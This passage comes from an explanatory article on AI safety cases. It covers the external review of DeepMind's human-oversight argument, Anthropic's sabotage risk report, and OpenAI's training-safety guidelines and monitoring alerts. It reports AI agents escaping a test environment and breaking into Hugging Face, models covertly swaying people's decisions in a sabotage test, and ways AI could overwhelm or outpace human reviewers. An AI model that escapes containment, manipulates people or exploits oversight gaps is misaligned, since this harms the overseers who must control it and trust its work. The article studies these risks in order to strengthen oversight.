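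The safety case diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this premise. Barrett and colleagues found neither, only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees, which they call an intuitive analogy. The analogy works only if ordinary supervision has prevented severe harm, companies will supervise AI at least as closely as they supervise people, and AI resembles people in the ways that matter for supervision.

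#### How the external reviewers worked

The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not adopt one another's views. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how an AI inside the company could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence for individual claims, and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset developers' tendency to look for evidence that it is safe.

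People working under ordinary oversight have caused great damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases the ordinary controls failed to stop an ordinary change, without anyone having to hide anything.

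These examples are good evidence against the word "cannot", but Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both cases were also accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with sabotage. They still matter for sabotage, because a misaligned AI might do as much damage with a change that looked like an honest mistake, and a reviewer who missed the mistake when it was honest would presumably also miss it when it was deliberate.

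#### The counter-case on human oversight

One of the three counter-cases concerns DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. Its most basic objection is that the safety case doesn't define "default oversight": who reviews the AI's work, what they can refuse, how quickly they can intervene, or how they would shut the AI down. Barrett and colleagues think that without these details, nobody can properly review a claim that default oversight exists. In a record like the pharmacy's, the rows for information, authority, time and workload would be blank.

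The other objections concern how supervising an AI differs from supervising a person. An AI can work too fast and produce too much for people to realistically review. Many copies of the same model can make the same mistake, so their errors may not be independent. A model with superhuman coding skill might write changes that its reviewers can't follow, and would then need little stealth. Companies also have financial reasons to loosen supervision as they come to trust the system. DeepMind had itself listed several of these doubts, but Barrett and colleagues found that it had not resolved them.

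They also use one of DeepMind's own test results against it. In an experiment on sabotaging decisions, models swayed people's choices 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. In addition, if AI systems help write the software that monitors later AI systems, the oversight may no longer be independent of what it oversees.

The published argument gives no basis for putting a figure on default oversight, so an assessor should give it no credit until someone describes and tests it. This does not mean that DeepMind supervises its models badly.

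DeepMind had little contact with the reviewers. It clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before they began, and it had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. In describing these contacts, the reviewers mention no reply to their criticisms. They thank DeepMind for publishing the case, which they found unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses.

The reviewers also had trouble working out the purpose of the case. DeepMind cites it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document that describes the model and its tests, but in its safety framework DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The case may therefore have been a research exercise that played no part in the decision to deploy the model. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, an untested premise about oversight is a much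 smaller fault. DeepMind could have avoided the confusion by stating on the first page which decision, if any, the case supported.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic publishes a related kind of document, a report on the risk that its model might sabotage the work of the company or its customers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR had better access than the DeepMind reviewers, because Anthropic shared an unredacted version and other materials. It found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would improve it in places. METR reviewed versions from February and March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

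According to the newsletter savvymonk, a second-hand source, the safeguards in Anthropic's safety case include code review and reports from employees who notice bad behaviour. Code review before a change goes live is a verification barrier, and an employee's report can start a compensation barrier. However, the newsletter also reports that Anthropic made only a modest effort to find out how reliable the employees' reports are, and that nobody has tested the monitoring system end to end.

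The newsletter also says that an AI supervisor flags about 10,000 items a week. Spending five minutes on each would take about 830 hours, the work of about 21 full-time employees. Anthropic may well filter the flags further before anyone sees them. But a safety case that relies on people to follow up on such flags has to include how many they receive and how many they can handle, as the pharmacy's entry does for orders.

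OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026, after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page calls the paper a set of initial guidelines covering technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and not to the use of the finished model. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

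The paper gives people several different jobs. Staff check training data by hand, alongside AI agents that clean it. An on-call employee receives urgent alerts about a model's behaviour. Senior managers approve the safety case before training starts. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review the safety case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and wants each of them to be able to veto the training run.

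The on-call job has the best design for safety, because the training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. An employee who is asleep or overwhelmed therefore delays the run rather than causing an accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a similar rule that OpenAI was already using in August. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under this rule, a dangerous activity could continue for an hour.

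There is a little evidence that an hour can be fast enough. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the record of the July incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI built the system after that incident and knew what to catch, so the replay is a weak test of how the system would handle a new one. In a real incident in September, the system took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. Both results mainly concern detection and speed. To claim credit for the on-call employee, OpenAI would also need to know how often employees dismiss real alerts as false, which it could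 measure by planting test alerts.

The benefit of the managers' vetoes is harder to estimate. Any one of them can stop a run, so the group should miss less than a single manager would. But they all read the same safety case, so they may all miss a hazard it leaves out. According to IT之家, OpenAI also wants the managers in charge of training to answer for the safety case in their performance appraisals. That could make them more careful, but it could also make them reluctant to write down defeaters unless the company rewards people for finding them.

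By November, safety cases had become part of OpenAI's process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It also says that OpenAI uses several layers of protection to depend less on any single one. A human reviewer could be one of those layers, but the others reduce the risk from a bad review only if they don't miss the same problems.

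### When the safety case becomes paperwork

Critics of safety cases object that organisations can produce an impressive document without making anything safer. For example, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the accident, concluded in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had missed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe.

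AI companies are open to the same criticism. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, says the company is not taking enough care as it goes from one launch to the next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases might not be enough, but would be "miles ahead" of current practice if the company fully implemented "the real versions". Barrett and colleagues also accept that a safety case helps people understand the risks only in a culture that treats it as a tool for that purpose, and they want reviewers to look for evidence of such a culture.

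The most useful evidence is probably a decision that changed because of the safety case. In the sample entry, the test result led the hospital to cap the AI's work at 8,000 orders a month, and an open defeater kept the AI from starting. If a company has written ten safety cases and none has delayed a launch, restricted a system or led to a new control, it probably made its decisions before writing them, though its systems may all have been safe from the start. An outsider can ask for examples of changed decisions without technical knowledge.

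External review also helps, but it is slow. A single round of comments that requires four person-months of work would take six full-time reviewers about three weeks. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI cancelled the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after Astra's release. Reviewing a whole case for every new version may therefore be unrealistic. Listing the events that would invalidate each claim reduces the work, because reviewers can start with the claims that the new version has invalidated. In the pharmacy, a new version of the AI would invalidate the claim about the pharmacists' miss probability, but the test of the dose limit would remain valid if the new version made the same kinds of error.

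The objection is strongest against long documents that nobody outside the safety team reads. The entry for a human review can fit on one page, and most of its rows record facts the organisation already needs to run the review, such as how long a check takes and who can stop the system. If nobody can fill in those rows, the organisation should give the review no credit.
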